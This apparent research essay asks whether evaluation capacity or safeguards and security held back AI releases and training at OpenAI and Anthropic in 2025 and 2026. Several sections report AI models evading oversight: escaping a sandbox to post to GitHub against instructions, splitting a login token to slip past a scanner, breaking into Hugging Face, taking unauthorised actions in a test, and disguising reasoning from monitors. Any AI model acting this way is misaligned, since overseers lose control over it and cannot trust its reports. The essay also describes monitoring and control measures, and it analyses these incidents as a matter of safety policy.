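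Goldratt's routine works worst for inputs that take about as long to expand as a model takes to release, such as newly trained testers or a more secure test environment, because the bottleneck may have moved to a different station by the time the new capacity is ready. The problem is smaller for inputs that expand much faster or much more slowly. Managers can add computing power within hours, so they could repeat the routine several times in one release. A shortage of biologists may last for years, which leaves plenty of time to find it and respond.

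High costs of delay also undermine the order of Goldratt's steps, which puts free improvements before new capacity. That order makes sense if a new machine is expensive and waiting is cheap. At $7.7 million a day, spending a week looking for free improvements while a finished model waits would cost $54 million, slightly more than 50 extra testers cost for a year. A developer in that position should buy chips and start hiring immediately, while it looks for wasted time.

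It should start even earlier on slow inputs. A company that expects its next model to be much better at biology can look for biologists while the model is still in training, before they become the constraint. It can also keep more testers than it needs on average, as Blackstone recommends for the stations around a bottleneck, and have them write new tests between launches. Some of this preparation will prove unnecessary, but at these prices a few idle testers cost much less than a late launch.

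## What held back releases and training runs in 2025 and 2026

At least a dozen delays to releases, internal use or training at OpenAI and Anthropic became public between July 2025 and November 2026. Each may have had one or more of several causes: the model was waiting for tests, it had failed one, its safeguards or the company's security weren't ready, a government had intervened, or the company was short of computing power. More evaluation capacity directly shortens only the wait for tests.

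### Four tests for a binding constraint

Economists who advise poor countries have a similar problem. A country may lack schools, roads, electricity and credit all at once, and its government needs to know which shortage is holding back growth. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) gives four tests for finding it, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) applies them to education and skills.

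An obvious shortage isn't necessarily the one that matters. Santos and Hani compare Ghana, which greatly expanded its schooling after 1970, with Thailand, which did so less. Income per person boomed in Thailand but stagnated in Ghana. More schooling apparently did little for Ghana because something else was missing or the pupils weren't learning much.

The table gives the four tests and an equivalent for AI evaluation. The last column is an extrapolation, since the economists wrote about countries.

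| Test | Sign that a country lacks skills | Sign that a developer lacks evaluation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow price is high | Skilled workers earn far more than others | An extra tester would bring launches forward by days |
| Results move when the constraint moves | Investment grows as more skilled people become available | Launches speed up when evaluators gain staff or access, and slow down when they lose them |
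| People try to get round it | Firms pay to train their own workers | Developers reuse old results or redesign a release so that it needs fewer tests |
| Those who need it least do best | Industries that need few skills thrive | Models that need little testing launch with the shortest delays |

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, explains the last test with animals. Camels thrive where there is no water and hippos don't, so a place with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water.

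Each test can mislead on its own. METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000, which suggests that evaluators are scarce, but the same people could earn a lot by building models. Santos and Hani therefore say that nobody can identify the most binding constraint without checking the other inputs. For AI, the main alternatives are safeguards and security.

### A launch that waited for tests

On 11 July 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was postponing its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and modify. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

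This is the clearest public case of a finished model waiting for tests. OpenAI concluded that even the version it had retrained to be dangerous stayed below its threshold for high risk. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no new safeguard had to be ready before the release. More testers and computing power could probably have brought the date forward, except where OpenAI was waiting for outside reviewers. However, OpenAI had already delayed the model in June because researchers wanted to improve it, so some of that work may still have been unfinished in July.

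An open-weight model depends unusually heavily on testing before release, because the company can't tighten the filters later on copies running on other people's computers, as it can for a model on its own servers. Testing delayed gpt-oss, the model that needed it most, as you would expect if evaluation capacity were scarce.

### Releases that waited for safeguards

Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos Preview thoroughly enough to give it to selected partners in April 2026, but did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

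Anthropic paused general releases because of its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause, which Amodei disclosed in November, delayed some launches. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had evidently tested them and found them inadequate, so it was waiting for engineers to improve them. Amodei didn't say which models were affected or when the pause had started, and by early December Anthropic had not announced an end to the pause.

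More evaluation capacity could still have helped a little, because testers have to attack each improved version. Suppose engineers need eight days to improve a filter, testers need two days to attack it, and the filter needs five rounds of this. The work would take 50 days. Halving the testing time would save five days, while halving the engineering time would save 20. If testing took as long as engineering, halving either would save the same amount of time. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published how long each step took.

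### Delays caused by the government

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to AISN's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

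Anthropic had already finished its pre-release tests and launched, so a larger test team would have prevented the withdrawal only if more evidence would have satisfied officials. It's hard to tell what they wanted. Axios reported in August that companies briefed on the government's new review framework still didn't know how long a review would take, who would see the models, or what officials hoped to learn. The government itself may have been short of evaluators if officials spent most of those 19 days testing, but extra evaluators would have made no difference if they spent them negotiating.

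### A fault that testing missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described an earlier pause in staff use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff was using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had not caught.

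In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the task's general instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later to avoid detection.

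OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that evaluates a whole session rather than one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the problem sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account and had seen no serious circumvention since.

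Running the old tests more often would not have prevented this pause, because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. A test with much longer tasks might have exposed the problem before staff started using the model. But OpenAI would then have had to make the same repairs earlier, so the model might not have been ready for normal use much sooner. The main benefit would have been less damage before the model was repaired.

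### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then checked each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

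That pause was for security reasons. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, for mixed reasons. The company was using smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour, validate the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

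Faster testing would have shortened the hold only if the tests finished after the security work, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which finished first. The security work was also slowing the tests. Many of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments, although those for safety and alignment had priority. At a security conference that month, OpenAI staff said they were slowing down testing while they upgraded security, according to Axios. Evaluation capacity may well have been too low in August, but the shortage was of secure environments, and a new tester would have had to wait for one too.

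OpenAI's new monitoring also takes computing power. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at each token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors (inference). With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could run only about 83% as much monitored work as before. A 50-day training run would lengthen by less than 10 days, because training also involves updating the model's weights, which isn't inference. Unlike a pause, this overhead applies to every later run. Neither company attributed a delay to a shortage of computing power, though safeguards like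 these could create such a shortage.

### Astra's delayed release

In the same month, OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra, a new model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from additional evaluations that Astra did reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

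OpenAI took 25 days to determine whether Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100% on one public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. A bigger team could have done this work sooner. But OpenAI had been applying its strictest security rules to Astra since 7 August, so a quicker answer would probably not have brought the launch forward. A quicker answer would have helped if Astra had been below the threshold, because OpenAI could then have lifted the restrictions sooner.

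The extra weeks went largely into safeguards. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. By November, the company had released GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

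### Anthropic's training pause and training delay

Anthropic also paused training, but didn't say so until about 1 September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. Anthropic built a system that automatically blocks a model's attempts to escape or exploit its test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

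Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that around 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each of these teams had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, so more testers would not have shortened the wait.

The November delay affected an earlier stage, pre-training. Anthropic postponed it from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. The delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A shortage of evaluators probably didn't cause the delay, because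 they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they may be needed in January to judge whether alignment has improved enough.

Some news stories merged this delay with the pause on general releases. Another passage in the same essay, also quoted by CyberScoop, attracted less attention but fits the bottleneck argument better. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Testing was at least part of the reason, so more evaluation capacity might have let staff use the model sooner. He didn't name the model or say how long the restriction lasted.

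### What the four tests suggest

Testing was the company's main stated reason for the delay in only one of these dozen cases, gpt-oss. It was part of the reason in two others, OpenAI's largest training run and Anthropic's limit on internal use. The four diagnostic tests also give more support to safeguards and security as the constraint.

No company has published a shadow price, but how much a company commits to relieving a shortage is a rough substitute. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, and later began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. OpenAI said its security upgrades had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither has announced a transfer of similar size into evaluation. Evaluators command high salaries, but the companies' largest visible efforts were in areas other than evaluation.

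AISI, a major evaluator, suspended testing until around 1 October for most evaluations, which created something close to a natural experiment on whether launches slow when evaluation capacity falls. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. This shows only that Anthropic wasn't waiting for AISI, since Anthropic's own testers and METR were still working. By contrast, OpenAI restarted its largest run soon after its new security requirements were in place.

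Developers try to get round a shortage of safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, OpenAI planned the same for Astra's strongest hacking abilities, and risky requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model. These arrangements let a company release something before its safeguards are good enough for an unrestricted launch. Developers also get round testing, as when Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5. But the easiest way to avoid a long test is to run a shorter one, and launch dates don't show when a developer has done this.

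The camels-and-hippos test is harder to apply because the most capable models need both more testing and stronger safeguards, so either could explain a late release. A better approach is to compare two releases that need similar tests but different safeguards. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are roughly such a pair. Both needed tests of dangerous abilities, but Mythos Preview, which was for trusted partners, needed less protection against misuse and came out about two months earlier. The models weren't identical, and Anthropic may have used part of the time for other improvements, but the comparison suggests that safeguards were the constraint.

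### Is a training pause a rope?

OpenAI's hold in August and Anthropic's delay in November look somewhat like Goldratt's rope, which lets material into a factory only as fast as the slowest station can use it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In a factory, these models would be unfinished goods piled up in front of the bottleneck, and another training run would add to the pile.

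Unlike an unfinished widget, a model can benefit its developer even if it is never released, and it can do harm before anyone outside has access. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. The reasons for holding work back also differ, since Goldratt does it because starting too early is wasteful, while OpenAI stopped some training because the training itself had become dangerous.

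Goldratt's rope also works continuously, letting another item into the factory each time the slowest station finishes one. OpenAI instead stopped one large run until it had met a set of requirements, and Anthropic is doing something similar. Securing a company's computing clusters protects many later models, so the next run doesn't have to wait for that work again. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that pacing likewise means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

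Goldratt tells the faster stations to stop when the bottleneck has enough work, whereas Anthropic moved people from the faster stages of its work to the bottleneck. According to CyberScoop, Amodei prefers pausing training to limiting computing power because a pause gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Goldratt's rope creates no such incentive because it only keeps the other stations from running ahead of the bottleneck.

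Even where the comparison works, the bottleneck in these cases was mostly security, alignment or safeguards. A company that trained models only as fast as its testers could evaluate them would be much closer to Goldratt's example, but neither company has described doing that.

### Confidence in safety

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman wrote on X that he expected confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress. A company can become more confident because its models are safer or because it has better evidence about them, and evaluation can supply only the evidence. More testing could therefore bring forward the launch of a safe model that nobody can yet show is safe, but it would give the company more reasons to delay an unsafe one.

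According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wanted to be extremely confident that it understood what its models could do, could measure it, and was holding them to higher standards of alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. If alignment is hard to verify, evaluation could still become the constraint, though the shortage would be of valid tests rather than of people to run existing ones.

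Sceptics doubt that safety concerns caused the delays. Some online commentators suspected that OpenAI was using its pause to excuse disappointing finances. Others replied that a summer pause could hardly explain weak results from before it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pre-training one generation of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause, and a third argued that moving engineers to safety work, as Anthropic was doing, would be expensive to do just for show.

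*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, approved of the extra caution, or been reacting to something else.

Other critics accept that the pauses were real but consider them too weak. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expresses doubt that OpenAI's slowdown will survive commercial pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. In September he described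 Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he revised the figure to 85.

The disagreement matters for evaluation capacity because different rules would create different bottlenecks. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve to match. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Companies could then no longer release models before testing was finished, so a shortage of licensed testers could delay releases. Lifland also supports mandatory testing, but expects more from limits on the computing power used for companies' AI research. Such limits would slow development even if evaluators had plenty of time.

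### Harm before release

Focusing on release dates may also miss much of the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in and the long-running model's escape from its sandbox support his argument, at least for harm from the model's own behaviour. Public release still matters for misuse, since most criminals can't use a model that a company keeps to itself.

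On this view, the important delays are those to training and internal use, and evaluators would have to work earlier to help with them. But earlier testing has its own risk, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Evaluating a dangerous model faster without securing the test environment could make an accident more likely.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates there. Some staff think certain models may never be fit for release. Some insiders expect a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

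If these employees are right, the models are failing their tests or would fail better ones, and more evaluators would not speed up the release. Models that disguise their reasoning are also harder to evaluate, so a test might take longer and still leave the company unsure. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

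### Delays that companies keep quiet

Companies choose which delays to disclose and how to explain them. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that, after the late-July incidents, it had paused training for several weeks. The dates suggest that the pause had already begun by 14 August or began soon afterwards.

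A company that delays a model for safety can present itself as responsible, which is especially useful when it is about to sell shares. It gains much less from admitting that a finished model had to wait because it hadn't booked enough testers, and it has little reason to announce that it cut tests short to launch on time. Waits for testing and shortages of computing power are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests. The record is stronger evidence for the claim that safeguards and security can delay a model than for the claim that testing rarely does.

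The last column of the table rates the evidence for the cause of each delay. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the company's own account.

| Case | Main cause | Would more evaluation capacity have helped? | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, July to August 2025 | Waiting for tests | Probably | Moderate: stated at the time, but other work may have continued |
| Mythos Preview limited to partners, April 2026; Fable 5 public in June | Safeguards | Slightly | Moderate: the public version added safeguards |
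| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Government | Unknown | Strong on the order, weak on what officials wanted |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government | Unknown | Moderate: few details are public |
| Pause in internal use of OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Failures during use | Only with different tests | Strong: OpenAI described specific failures |
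| OpenAI's two-week training pause, disclosed August 2026 | Security | No | Strong: it followed a known break-in |
| OpenAI's largest training run, restarted 28 August 2026 | Security and evidence of alignment | Possibly | Moderate: the last task to finish is unknown |
| Astra's release, slowed in August 2026 | Safeguards, after tests found critical hacking ability | Slightly | Strong: OpenAI published test results |
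| Anthropic's training pause, disclosed September 2026 | Security | No | Moderate: the exact dates are unknown |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases, disclosed November 2026 | Misuse filters that fell short of its standard | Slightly | Moderate: no models or dates named |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use of a model, disclosed November 2026 | Testing, monitoring and controls | Possibly | Weak: one sentence in an essay |
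| Anthropic's pre-training delay, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Security and alignment | Probably not | Moderate: clear reasons, but no outside confirmation |
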